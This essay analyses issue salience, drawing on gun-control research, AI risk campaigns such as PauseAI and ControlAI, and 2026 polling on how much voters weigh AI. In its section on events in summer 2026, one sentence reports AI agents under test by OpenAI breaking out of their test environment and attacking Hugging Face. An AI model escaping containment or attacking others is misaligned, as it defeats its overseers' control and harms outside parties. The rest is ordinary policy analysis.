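# Issue salience and AI risk campaigning

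## What is issue salience, and how can a popular policy go nowhere?

Issue salience is the weight people give to an issue relative to other issues, whatever their view on it. Political scientists use the idea to explain why voters act on some of their opinions but not others. Some groups campaign for limits on advanced AI because they fear it could cause a catastrophe or human extinction. They often say that most of the public already agrees with them, and that governments do little because few voters treat AI as a priority.

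### The basic terms

Suppose a town council is considering closing the street outside a primary school to cars at drop-off time. A resident's *position* is whether she supports or opposes the closure. The *salience* of the closure is how much it matters to her compared with rents, buses and council tax. She can firmly support the closure and still not think about it when she votes.

*Strength of feeling* is how strongly she feels about the closure when somebody brings it up. It often accompanies salience, but one can be high while the other is low. Her neighbour may get angry about school traffic at a dinner party and then vote on taxes, as he always does. Psychologists treat both as parts of attitude strength, which Miller and Peterson, in *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*, define as how far an attitude is stable, resists change, affects how a person processes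 information and guides behaviour. They complain that social psychologists long treated the parts as interchangeable, while political scientists studied one part and ignored the rest. Separating the parts matters for the gun studies below, where they point in opposite directions.

The *agenda* is the short list of issues that the public, the media or a government attends to at a given time. The council may have room for five items this month, and the closure might not be one of them even if most of the town supports it.

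An *issue public* is the minority who care enough about one issue to follow it and act on it. Here it might be a few dozen parents at the school gate and the shopkeepers on the corner who expect to lose trade, who read the minutes and turn up to the meeting. The term goes back to *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), in which Converse argued that few people outside a small elite have a connected set of political beliefs, though many belong to some narrower public with real opinions on a single subject.

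Later research gave the idea firmer support. *Government policy and citizen passion* (Krosnick, 1990) reports that people who regard their attitude on a policy as personally important think about it often, see competing candidates as further apart on it, and base their presidential preferences on it. Their attitudes also resist change and stay stable over long periods. Krosnick describes the American public as many small issue publics, with most people belonging to very few. Which ones a person joins depends on self-interest, social identity and values. An elected official therefore faces a different small group of attentive people on each issue, and a large, mostly inattentive remainder.

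### Counting the votes that move

A politician who wants to keep her seat needs to consider how many people's votes depend on a proposal. She has little reason to ask how many people agree with it, because most of them will vote on something else, or for the party they always vote for, whatever she does.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 voters support a rule and 300 oppose it, and that 3% of the supporters and 12% of the opponents would change their vote over it. A candidate who backs the rule gains 21 votes (3% of 700) and loses 36 (12% of 300), so she ends up 15 votes worse off even though 70% of voters agree with her.

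Supporters would match the opponents' 36 votes if a little over 5% of them (36 of 700) voted on the issue. More generally, the majority wins when supporters' rate of voting on the issue, as a fraction of opponents' rate, is larger than the ratio of opponents to supporters. With a 700–300 split, that threshold is three-sevenths, so supporters can win if they are slightly less than half as likely as opponents to vote on the issue, but not if they are only a quarter as likely.

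In the same example, the campaign could break even by raising salience enough that 15 more of its existing supporters vote on the issue, or by persuading 100 opponents to become supporters. After 100 conversions, with the two rates unchanged, 800 supporters would yield 24 votes for the campaign and 200 opponents would yield 24 against. Even the figure of 100 is optimistic, because it assumes that the converts include a proportionate share of the opponents who vote on the issue, and Krosnick found that people who care a lot are the hardest to persuade. If the campaign converts only lukewarm opponents, the 36 hostile votes remain. It could then win over all 264 other opponents and still lose, since 3% of 964 supporters is only 29 votes.

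Uncertainty pushes a politician the same way. She doesn't know exactly who cares about an issue, but she can be surer of winning the votes of people who care intensely. Hill (2022), in *Frustrated Majorities*, argues that this is why candidates sometimes side with an intense minority over a less intense majority. Using game theory, he shows that candidates also weigh the size of each side, so the minority does not always get its way. He also disputes that siding with an intense minority is a failure of democracy, since a politician who gives weight to intensity may be representing her constituents quite well.

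Popular policies can also fail on subjects that stir little passion. Indiana's townships are small units of local government that date from when a trip to the county seat took half a day on horseback. Polls showed large majorities in favor of a 2007 campaign to transfer the townships' remaining duties to the counties, but the campaign failed. On her blog, Sheila Kennedy attributes the failure to salience, saying that a small group with a concentrated interest beat a large group with a diffuse one.

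### The case of gun permits

American gun control is a well-known example. About three-quarters of Americans favoured it between 1959 and 1977, and Smith (1980) took the title of *The 75% Solution* from that figure. The General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of American adults, asks whether people should need a police permit to buy a gun. *The Gun Control Paradox*, published in Contexts after the 2012 shooting at a Connecticut school, reported that the survey had asked this 25 times since 1972 and support had never fallen below 70%. Congress and most state legislatures did not pass a permit requirement.

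*Attitude-action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control* (Schuman and Presser, 1981) found that supporters of gun permits reported slightly stronger feelings than opponents in a national sample. This contradicted the usual explanation for the failure of popular gun control proposals, that opponents felt more strongly. But opponents were markedly more likely to report having written a letter, given money or both. Strong feeling was associated with action among opponents, though mostly not among supporters. Schuman and Presser suspected that this was because groups opposed to gun control were better organised.

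Schuman repeated the exercise in 2011 through the polling firm SurveyUSA. This time 57% favoured a permit law and 43% opposed it, a smaller majority than the General Social Survey's 74% of the year before. The question had offered the worry that such a law "would interfere too much with the right of citizens to own guns", and he thought that the wording and the method of interviewing might account for the drop. He then measured three things:

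- On feeling, supporters again came out ahead.
- On voting, when interviewers asked how much a candidate's position on gun permits mattered in a Congressional election, opponents gave it more weight.
- On action, 13% of opponents and 3% of supporters had both written to an official and given money.

Political scientist John Sides compared the 1978 and 2011 results in Washington Monthly and noted that the difference on voting was small in both years, while the difference on action was large and had grown. Pew Research Center (2013) asked the follow-up questions in a January 2013 survey and found similar results. Of those who thought gun rights should be the priority, 23% had given money to an organisation concerned with gun policy, compared with 5% of those who prioritised gun control. The gun-rights side was also about twice as likely to have contacted an official.

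Fair evidence supports the organisational explanation. In Schuman's 2011 survey, 34% of the most active opponents belonged to the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights group, compared with 4% of the other opponents. Pew figures in Pacific Standard's *These Charts Help Explain NRA Politics* show that 46% of gun owners in the NRA had contacted an official about gun policy, compared with 15% of owners outside it. Most gun owners are outside the NRA, and they contact officials only slightly more often than people without guns, 12% of whom had done so in a Pew survey covered by The Washington Times (2017). These figures don't show whether the NRA makes people active or attracts people who already are.

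### Whether politicians respond

None of this proves that legislators calculate how their votes will affect their re-election. The best test comes from the US Senate, where senators serve six-year terms and a third of the seats come up for election every two years, so at any vote some senators are close to an election and others are not. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) compares these two groups. If an intense minority influences senators through its votes, a senator who disagrees with it should vote her own view early in her term and the minority's view near the end.

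Democratic senators were 7 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to cast a pro-gun vote in the last two years of a term than colleagues earlier in theirs, and around 10 points more likely when Bouton and colleagues compared each senator's own votes over time. Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa voted on guns eleven times in the period. His one pro-gun vote, in 2008, was also the only one of the eleven that fell in the last two years of a term. Republicans, whose own views already matched the gun-rights minority's, did not shift.

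Other results fit this explanation. Democrats who were retiring or held very safe seats did not shift. Democrats from states with very few gun-magazine subscribers can ignore the pro-gun minority, and those from states with very many have to please it all the time, so neither group shifted. On environmental votes, where the intense minority is green, Republicans moved toward its position near elections, though only by about 2 points. On abortion, which has intense minorities on both sides, neither party shifted.

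Party explains far more than the timing of elections does, since Republican senators were about 42 points more likely than Democrats to vote pro-gun. Still, a shift of 7 to 10 points can decide a close vote. Bouton and colleagues also doubt that money explains the effect, because spending on gun lobbying is about 2% of what the finance and insurance industry spends. Their paper opens with the background-check bill that the Senate failed to pass in April 2013, when polls showed 90% support. President Obama gave the public a similar explanation for that failure. He said, "Ultimately, you outnumber those who argued the other way", but added that the other side stays focused on the issue at election time.

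### How large is the difference?

Several later surveys suggest that the gun-rights side is less exceptional than its reputation. Gallup (2017) found that 30% of gun owners and 20% of other voters would vote only for a candidate who shared their views on guns, with Republicans and Democrats almost level at 23% and 25%. It cautioned against seeing gun owners as devoted single-issue voters. *Who Thinks Their Freedoms to Buy or Own a Gun Are Restricted*, from the polling organisation PRRI, found the parties level again in 2023 data, at 41% and 40%. The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, analysed Pew's data on the six months after the Connecticut shooting and found that men on the pro-gun side made up 27% of the sample and accounted for 28 to 37% of the political acts, a lead but not a large one.

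Sean McElwee dissents most bluntly in *No, gun owners aren't more politically organized*, a 2018 opinion column. He cites a large academic election survey from 2016 in which 33% of gun owners and 32% of non-owners called gun access extremely important, and 10% of each group had contacted a federal politician. In a second survey, 49% of those who wanted an assault-weapons ban rated gun control very important, compared with 38% of those who did not. Brian Schaffner, who helped run that survey, warned him that "gun control" is a liberal way to frame the subject and that a question about gun rights might have reversed the result.

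Much of this evidence doesn't test the original claim. Gun owners and Republicans are poor stand-ins for opponents of gun laws, since 42% of Republicans in PRRI's data favoured stricter ones. Contacting a politician about any issue is different from writing to one about guns. And the finding that both sides call the issue equally important is consistent with Schuman and Presser, who never found that supporters felt less strongly than opponents.

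The choice of measure matters more than the survey year. The table applies rates from surveys that did compare the two sides to the example of 700 supporters and 300 opponents. The groups in these surveys differ somewhat, and real opinion does not split exactly this way, so the last column shows only the direction of the result for each measure.

| What people reported | Source | Gun-rights side | Gun-control side | Votes if a politician backs the rule |
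|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote to an official and gave money | Contexts, 2011 survey | 13% | 3% | 21 gained, 39 lost |
| Gave money | Pew Research Center, January 2013 | 23% | 5% | 35 gained, 69 lost |
| Gave money | Pew Research Center, later in 2013 | 12% | 3% | 21 gained, 36 lost |
| Would vote only for a candidate who agrees | Gallup, 2015 | 40% | 21% | 147 gained, 120 lost |
| Would reject a candidate over guns alone | Pew Research Center, later in 2013 | 41% | 31% | 217 gained, 123 lost |

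The minority wins if donations show who will really vote on the issue, as with the 12% and 3% in the worked example, but the majority wins if we rely on what people say about their own vote. Those statements look inflated. In 2017, 24% of voters told Gallup that they would vote only for a candidate who shared their view on guns, but fewer than 2% of respondents in Gallup's surveys that year named gun control as the country's most important problem. Donating costs money, so it is better evidence of commitment, but donors won't necessarily switch sides when they vote. The evidence that the minority on guns is more committed than the majority is good. It is uncertain whether the difference in voting alone is large enough to overturn a 70% majority, and letters, money and the NRA's organisation probably explain some of the influence that the simple example attributes to votes.

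### Why AI risk campaigns care

People who campaign on AI risk tend to think that most people agree with them but few vote on the issue. If they are right, winning more agreement will do little for them, and they would do better to spend their money getting a few more in every hundred of their existing supporters to choose candidates based on AI policy. The gun case suggests that strong feeling isn't enough, since supporters of gun permits already felt strongly and very few of them wrote a letter or sent a cheque.

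## What do AI risk campaigns say about salience?

AI risk campaigns agree that governments are doing far too little. They disagree about why, and only some of their explanations involve voters.

PauseAI, a federation of volunteer groups in more than 15 countries, wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most capable AI systems. ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies legislators, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations focus on the public and want people to make AI a priority because of harms closer to home than extinction.

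### Voters or legislators

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* attributes the lack of a pause mainly to a race in which companies and countries expect large rewards for reaching powerful AI first. PauseAI concedes that politicians who understood the danger might still refuse to slow their own country's industry. It adds that people underestimate how fast AI is improving and find the worst outcomes hard to take in. It denies that the cause is a shortage of concerned experts or public support, saying that most people already want AI to slow down.

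PauseAI's leaders now put more weight on voters. They say that policymakers face no constituency that cares about existential risk, roughly the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes control of its future. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing from ControlAI, more or less believes it, and does nothing. Speaking up would use up political capital, and she reasons that if the subject mattered, her constituents would be writing to her about it. PauseAI offers to supply those constituents through local groups, protests and emails. It wants to raise the share of supporters who would change their vote, which was 3% in the gun example.

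PauseAI says it ran into this problem at its conference in Brussels in February 2026, where an MEP agreed with it but asked for more public support. This is weak evidence, because a politician who asks for more public support may mean it or may be declining politely, and PauseAI made this case while asking donors for money.

ControlAI thinks most legislators have never heard of AI risk. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, by the originator of ControlAI's strategy, divides the work into four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them to care, and getting them to act. ControlAI largely skips persuasion because it thinks people already care about staying alive. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* therefore has only two stages: design policies against superintelligence, then inform everyone with a part in the democratic process and convince them to take a stance.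 This is still an argument about salience, but it concerns what is on Parliament's agenda more than what decides people's votes.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, who gave most of the UK briefings, explains why ControlAI asks legislators to sign a public statement. The group bet that no one would deal with the danger until it was common knowledge, meaning that legislators knew about it and knew that their colleagues did too. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. Growth was then steady until about 40 or 50 people had signed, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and each new signature took less work. PauseAI's leaders describe much the same mechanism when they compare a politician who speaks up alone to someone who takes a date to an empty restaurant and gets all the blame if the food is bad.

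ControlAI's pilot campaign won the support of 20 parliamentarians in less than three months, more than one in three of those it briefed. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to an outside analysis, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The latest figure is more than 125, from a July article in Fortune, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). The signatories range from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne.

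These numbers don't show the accelerating growth that ControlAI expected. It had 112 supporters early in 2026, so it gained about 13 more by May and perhaps few after that. It may have already recruited the people who were easiest to persuade, or put its effort into legislation and other countries. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, its founder, Andrea Miotti, credits the group with prompting hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which also warn about AI risk, testified.

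Voters seem to have played a small part in the UK campaign. García Martínez says that emails from constituents made the problem more salient to MPs, and ControlAI has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials in its campaign for a ban. But according to the outside analysis, more than 10,000 emails from UK subscribers directly produced only an estimated 5 to 10 signatures. Most signatures came from briefings. About half of the Westminster signatories are members of the House of Lords, who never face an election, so fear of losing votes cannot explain why they signed.

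ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* cites scientists and company heads who want the risk of extinction to be a global priority, says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the UK to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful systems, but doesn't mention a ban. A critic who replied to *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* looked up five MPs who had signed the statement and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. The others had said nothing about AI or had talked about subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. The critic doubted that any MP would put an AI takeover among their top five issues. Another reply argued that attention and information may be enough to get legislators to sign a vague statement, but that to pass a law that stops companies making a great deal of money, they would have to accept the worldview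 behind it.

ControlAI's strategist answered that the essay was meant to show that experts were wrong to say politicians would avoid the subject, and pointed to two House of Lords debates in January 2026. That is a fair defence of a narrower point. Over a hundred signatures are good evidence that legislators will sign a warning about extinction, but weak evidence that the issue is a high priority in their work. García Martínez encountered this gap when a parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

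### Extinction or everyday harms

In *From catastrophic to concrete*, written with Blue State, the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations argue that warnings of extinction are the wrong way to reach the public and have not produced sustained mobilisation. They think this is because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and can't connect the end of humanity to their own lives. Extinction also came last in the groups' own message test. Concern rises when the subject is job loss, damaged relationships or mental health. The groups plan to mobilise people around these everyday concerns, which would raise the political salience of AI and create what they call "policy demand" for structural measures against AI risks.

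ControlAI kept the word "extinction" in its statement against advice. Staff and MPs who saw an early draft told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word. ControlAI had earlier run shorter campaigns on other subjects, including deepfakes, but its strategist now regards talk of current harms as a way of avoiding the real subject.

The two findings are compatible because the audiences differ. A legislator in a private meeting has time to ask questions and hear which scientists share the worry, while someone who sees a message for a few seconds does not. García Martínez also attributes some of ControlAI's progress to everyday harms, since sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing laws were adequate and to want to know more.

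PauseAI's campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with jobs and then moves to catastrophic risk, although the group worries that its movement could drift away from the issue of extinction as it grows.

I expect the harder problem to be what people ask for once they care. A parent who worries about what a chatbot says to a child may be satisfied with age checks, and a worker who fears for her job may want retraining or a tax on automation. None of these measures would stop a company from training a more dangerous system. The everyday-harms strategy depends on these worries leading people to support limits on advanced AI, and higher salience for AI in general does not guarantee that.

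### Before or after something goes wrong

None of these groups proposes simply waiting for a disaster. PauseAI comes closest to relying on one, since it thinks an international treaty would almost certainly need a triggering event to overcome inertia. But it also thinks such moments are brief and only a movement already in place can use them, so organising has to come first. ControlAI's account depends less on events and more on knowledge spreading steadily from one legislator to the next.

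Two events in the summer of 2026 are relevant to both theories. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who backs ControlAI's campaign, told Ahmed that she "could not believe how far down" she had to scroll to find the news. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti called the outcry "a prime opportunity" for governments to start working towards an international ban.

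By then the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a signatory of ControlAI's statement, had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading is on 13 November 2026, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that such bills, which backbenchers bring without government support, rarely become law.

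Seventy backed the call for a ban, not far below the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. If the two groups largely overlap, asking for a ban did not drive most supporters away. The government still refused. PauseAI could reply that ministers had no reason to fear voters. But the refusal fits equally well with PauseAI's older explanation, that governments don't want to give up the economic and strategic benefits of AI.

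### The claim in four parts

Together, the campaigns' arguments amount to the claim that low salience is the *binding constraint* on AI policy, the one obstacle whose removal would change the outcome even if the others remained. No single group states the whole claim, and ControlAI relies on the public less than the others do. The claim assumes that voters give AI little weight today. Whether they do depends on how salience is measured and where AI ranks. The claim has four other parts, and evidence could count against any of them.

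| Part of the claim | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Support for limits on advanced AI already exists and is firm | How firm is the public's support for regulating AI? |
| Organised opposition is not what blocks action | Is AI regulation held back by low salience or by organised opposition? |
| Policy would follow if people gave AI more priority | Do governments follow the public more closely on salient issues? Which party gains when AI becomes salient? Can higher salience lead to worse policy? |
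| Campaigns can raise that priority | What makes an issue rise and fall on the public agenda? Which issues gained salience through campaigning rather than events? What raised the salience of AI in 2025 and 2026? |

PauseAI's claim that most people want AI to slow down is based on polls, and that support may not be firm. If people would change their minds after hearing that a pause might lead to job losses or let China take the lead, raising salience would also increase the number who vote against the campaigns. The 700 supporters in the earlier example might turn out to be 500.

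The campaigns acknowledge that they have opponents. García Martínez writes that technology companies and investors were mobilising up to $200 million before the 2026 midterms through two new super PACs, American political funds that can spend without limit on elections. PauseAI says that industry pressure can make a sympathetic politician back away. Both conclude that supporters need to organise, which makes sense only if organised supporters could outweigh the industry. If lobbying would defeat a bill even when voters cared about it, low salience would still be an obstacle, but overcoming it would not be enough to pass the bill.

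A government under pressure to act on AI might pass a law on deepfakes or data centres and leave the most advanced systems alone. The policy writer Anton Leicht has warned that making AI a popular cause could backfire on people who worry about catastrophic risk. A supporter's goals can also differ from a campaign's. Berger, for example, wants governments to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, but she also wants serious investment in British AI.

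ControlAI has shown that a small group can get a subject onto the agenda of some legislators, but not that the same methods work on millions of voters, who can't be briefed one at a time. If salience changes mostly in response to events, campaigns would do better to prepare for the next event than to spend heavily on publicity between events.

The claim holds only if all four parts are true. If each part independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. They probably aren't independent, since a strong industry lobby would weaken both the part about opposition and the part about policy following the public. If one part fails, a campaign can still do useful work, but it would need to change what it does. For example, ControlAI's briefings could matter even if voters never come to care about AI, as long as enough legislators act anyway.

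## How is salience measured, and where does AI stand?

The campaigns assume that voters give AI little weight. Pollsters' figures for that weight around the 2026 midterms ranged from 1% to 56%, mostly because they asked in different ways. Every way of asking has its own bias.

### The most-important-problem question

The standard measure is the *most-important-problem question*, which the polling firm Gallup has asked Americans since the 1930s. The current wording is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The interviewer offers no list, so people answer in their own words. Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults the question by telephone in July.

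Gallup then sorts the answers into nearly fifty categories, some as broad as "The government/Poor leadership" and some as narrow as school shootings. People can name more than one problem, so the September 2026 shares in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* add up to 133%. That month, 31% named an economic problem, 30% the government, 10% immigration and 7% the war in the Middle East. Gallup has also asked since August 1945 which party would handle the problem better.

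Gallup (2026) has no separate category for AI. The nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which presumably also includes complaints about smartphones and social media. Between November 2025 and September 2026, that category scored 1% in December, April, August and September, and less than half a per cent in every other month.

Half a per cent of 1,200 people is only six. Given Gallup's reported margin of error, a true share of 1% could appear in a single month as anything from about 0.2% to 1.8%. Concern about AI could therefore double without Gallup's monthly figures showing it clearly, and two months in a row at 1% may be the start of a rise or chance.

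Some answers about AI probably fall under other categories. A complaint about losing a job to a chatbot could count under "Unemployment/Jobs", and a complaint that Congress lets technology companies do as they like could count under the government. In September, the technology, jobs and "Other non-economic" categories totaled 7%. Unless many AI answers are among the 30% who blamed the government, at most about 7% of Americans named AI, and the real share is probably far smaller.

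### How important, or how bad?

In *On the salience of political issues* (2005), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued that Gallup's "most important problem" question mixes how important an issue is to people with how badly things are going with it. Someone may care about safe drinking water more than almost anything else but never mention it to Gallup as long as the water is safe.

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, Gallup found that 69% of Americans rated economic conditions poor and 86% named an economic problem as the most important. In January 2020, only 8% rated conditions poor and 10% named an economic problem. Americans had less to complain about in 2020, but it is hard to believe they cared only an eighth as much about the economy.

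An issue can get worse without becoming more salient, because problems compete for public attention. Between early March and early April 2020, as businesses closed, the share of people who rated the economy poor rose from 11% to 39%. The share who named an economic problem stayed at 13%, presumably because people were more concerned about the pandemic.

Both flaws matter for AI. AI risk campaigns most want to count people who fear something that hasn't happened yet. A voter who thinks there is a serious chance of catastrophe within ten years could still correctly answer "inflation" when an interviewer asks about the most important problem "today". In 2026, she could also have named a war, high fuel prices or an unpopular president.

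One possible remedy is to ask about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem". Jennings and Wlezien compared the two wordings in *Distinguishing Between Most Important Problems and Issues?* (2011) and found that they drew largely the same answers. If people take "issue" to mean "problem", changing the word doesn't remove the flaw.

A rough check from the end of 2025 gives a similar result. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important issue in their own words, and 41% named the economy, 21% politics, 13% immigration and 6% health care. In Gallup's November poll, 30% named economic problems, 27% the government, 13% immigration and 5% health care. The subjects both pollsters report are in the same order, but this is only suggestive because the samples and coding differ.

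### Lists, ratings, rankings and candidates

Pollsters have several alternatives to the open question, the cheapest of which is to have people pick one, two or three issues from a list. This needs no coding, but people can choose only the issues the pollster has listed. In February 2026, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) offered likely voters eight issues: the economy, immigration, national security, health care, education, energy policy, taxes and climate change. A voter who cared only about AI could not say so. Listing AI creates the opposite bias, because it reminds people of a subject they might not have thought of. Allowing more picks also raises the figure for almost every issue.

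The Argument, an American magazine that runs its own polls, let voters pick their top two issues, and 6% picked AI. The Joseph Rainey Center for Public Policy allowed three picks in September 2026, and 12% picked AI. For comparison, UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* cites a Rainey study in which 57% put food, gasoline or utilities among their three biggest concerns.

In a rating question, the pollster asks how important each issue is, one at a time, so issues don't compete with each other. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about 16 issues this way before the midterms, and 44% of registered voters called AI "very important" to their vote. AI ranked 11th, but the exact rank means little because abortion (46%), gun policy (45%) and the size of the federal government (43%) had similar shares.

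Ratings let respondents call any number of issues very important. Pew's percentages for 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter gave about eight issues that rating. A single vote can't reflect all eight if the voter prefers different candidates on different issues. Supporters of Democratic candidates called more than nine issues very important on average, and supporters of Republican candidates about seven. This accounts for some of the party gap on AI, which 54% of Democratic supporters and 34% of Republican supporters called very important. AI still ranked only ninth among Democratic supporters.

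A third method makes people choose between issues. The pollster shows each person two randomly selected issues, asks which matters more, repeats this many times, and ranks the issues by how often each is chosen. This works for lists too long to rank in one go, and it prevents people from calling everything important. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, ranks AI 29th of 39 issues.

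Rankings also have a weakness, because they measure the average voter. Suppose 100 townspeople compare four issues. Ninety of them put the cost of living first, crime second, bus services third and AI last. The other ten put AI first and keep the rest in the same order. AI wins 10% of its comparisons, while bus services win 30% because ninety people put them above AI. Buses therefore rank above AI, even though nobody will base their vote on buses and ten people may well base theirs on AI. Rankings can hide the kind of issue public that made gun control hard to pass.

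The last approach infers an issue's importance from people's choices instead of asking them about it. Researchers invent pairs of candidates whose positions vary at random, ask people which one they would vote for, and calculate how much each position shifts the choice, so respondents don't have to know or admit what moves them. But respondents have just read each candidate's position on AI, which voters in a real race may never hear. The method therefore shows how much AI could affect votes if candidates made it prominent, which may be far more than it does now.

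Inferring an issue's weight from real votes is even harder, because voters choose between parties that each hold positions on many issues. In the July survey behind Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026), 42% of registered voters thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against President Trump, including 81% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Many Democrats who called AI very important would have voted the same way if AI did not exist.

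### The latest figures

The table groups the AI results by question type. The last column shows AI's percentage divided by the total for all issues, which corrects for the number of answers each person could give. For the two-pick and three-pick questions, the total is calculated as if everyone used all their picks.

| Type of question | Source | Result for AI | AI's share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
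| Open: most important problem | Gallup, September 2026 | 1%, for technology in general | under 1% |
| Open: up to five priorities for government | AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) | No AI figure in its summary | – |
| One issue from a list | Rasmussen Reports, February 2026 | AI not on the list | – |
| What drove your vote | Cygnal, November 2026, in Mills (2026) | 1%, last | about 1% |
| Top two issues | The Argument | 6% | 3% |
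| Top three issues | Rainey Center, September 2026 | 12% | 4% |
| Ranking of a long list | Blue Rose Research | 29th of 39 | – |
| Rate each issue | Pew Research Center, October 2026 | 44% "very important", 11th of 16 | 5% |
| Rate each factor in your vote | NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | 23% "crucial", 33% "major factor", for data centres | – |

In the exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56% (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Both answers concern data centres rather than AI as a whole, and many of the 56% may have had their electricity bills in mind.

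According to CBS News (2026), about nine in ten voters in the exit poll called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said so of the cost of living. Data centres were well behind both, at a little over half. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) misread the poll when it reported that a majority of voters had called data centres "a top issue".

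Nine days later Newsweek ran a story with nearly the opposite headline, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). It quotes Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who told a webinar that AI "was literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes. The article gives neither the question wording nor the sample, and Cygnal is a partisan firm. Still, 1% is close to Gallup's figure and about what one would expect from a question that makes people choose among issues.

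Emerson College's September poll looks like the outlier. UA.News, relying on another outlet's report, said AI regulation ranked immediately after immigration and gasoline prices. But a rank means little without the full list of issues. Voters in Pew's survey would also have ranked AI third if Pew had asked only about immigration, energy policy and AI.

### Why one public gives such different numbers

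AI is less unusual here than it seems. The next table compares results from the open question and the rating question for nine subjects. Gallup interviewed adults in September and Pew Research Center interviewed registered voters in October, and their labels for the subjects don't match exactly.

| Subject | Named as most important problem (Gallup) | Rated "very important" to vote (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
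| The economy | 31% | 84% |
| Health care | 3% | 68% |
| Education | 1% | 62% |
| Immigration | 10% | 59% |
| Crime | 1% | 52% |
| Abortion | 1% | 46% |
| Guns | under 0.5% | 45% |
| AI (Gallup: technology) | 1% | 44% |
| Environment and climate | 1% | 41% |

More than 60% of voters say education is very important to their vote, but only 1% of adults call it the country's most important problem. Most political issues show a similar gap. If 1% of adults name AI in Gallup's poll, that is the same share that name education, crime or abortion.

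Results differ partly because polls allow different numbers of answers. In December 2025 AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, asked 1,146 adults to name, in their own words, up to five issues the government should work on in 2026. About 70% mentioned an economic issue, 44% immigration and 41% health care. Gallup's figures for the same month were 35%, 19% and 4%. Many people evidently consider health care important, but not the most important issue. The same may be true of AI, although AP-NORC's summary doesn't include the share of people who mentioned it.

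The three AI figures are much closer than they appear once we account for the number of answers people gave. The Argument's 6% comes to 3% of all picks, Rainey's 12% to 4%, and Pew's 44% to 5% of all "very important" answers.

Prompting probably explains much of the remaining difference. AI gets 3% to 5% of the answers when pollsters mention it and 1% or less when Gallup does not. Polls on the war with Iran show how much prompting and an easier standard can together raise a number. In September, 7% of Americans told Gallup that war in the Middle East was the most important problem. *Voters More Worried About Iran War Than Immigration Or Crime* (Malley, 2026) reports that in October, 62% of registered voters told AP-NORC that the Iran war was "one of the most important issues", and 75% told Fox News that they were extremely or very concerned about it. Concern is the loosest test, because a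 person can be concerned about any number of things.

Ratings also make the differences between issues look smaller. In the Gallup figures, economic problems get about thirty times as many mentions as technology, while in Pew's ratings they score not quite twice as high as AI. Gallup's ratio is probably closer to how voters weigh these issues, because each voter has only one vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) likewise reports that an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. The same article mentions a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community, but that figure measures their position rather than how much they care.

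### Which number fits which claim

The right measure depends on the claim being tested. Gallup's and Cygnal's questions suit the claim that AI decided few votes in 2026, because they require people to choose. Both put AI at about 1%, so the campaigns are right to assume that voters give AI little weight relative to other issues. But Pew's figures contradict the claim that voters don't care about AI. Nearly half say that AI matters a lot to their vote, which the open question could not have captured.

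The choice of salience measure also determines the size of the *support-priority gap*, the difference between the share who back a policy and the share who rank its subject among their top issues. Suppose 70% support some limit on AI, leaving aside how firm that support is. The gap is 69 points using Gallup's 1%, 58 points using Rainey's 12%, and 26 points using the share who called AI very important. A campaign that wants to show untapped support has a reason to quote the 69-point gap.

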